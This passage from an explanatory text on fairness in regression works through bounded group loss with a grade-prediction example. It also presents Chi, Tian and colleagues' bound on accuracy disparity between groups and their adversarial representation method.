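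Bounded group loss, which Agarwal and colleagues proposed alongside their method for independence, caps each group's average loss. Suppose the university must predict grades as wX, with the same w for everyone. The most accurate choice is w = 1/3, with average squared errors of 0.556 in group 0 and 0.778 in group 1. A cap of 0.76 lowers w to 0.3, which reduces group 1's error to 0.76 and raises group 0's to 0.58. A cap below 0.75 cannot be met, because even a separate model for group 1 cannot get a lower error from this test.

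Capping each group's loss, or requiring equal losses across groups, ignores the direction of errors. In the three-score example, X − μ has an average squared error of 1.25 in both groups, although it is 0.5 too low on average in group 1 and 0.5 too high in group 0.

Chi, Tian and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Mitigating Accuracy Disparity in Regression*, aim for equal average squared errors across groups. They prove that the gap between the groups' errors is at most the sum of two terms, one that grows with the difference between the groups' outcome distributions and one that grows with the difference between their average predictions at the same outcome. Their method reduces the second term by training a representation that prevents an adversary from predicting the group, even when the adversary is also given the outcome. At the optimum, the representation satisfies separation.

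The developer cannot reduce the first term, which equals 8M² times the total variation distance between the groups' outcome distributions when outcomes and predictions lie between −M and M. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to the same event. For two groups whose outcomes lie between −1 and 1 and differ as much as in the three-score example, the distance is about 0.38 and the first term is 3.1. The largest possible gap in squared error is 4, so the bound guarantees little unless the groups' outcomes have nearly the same distribution.
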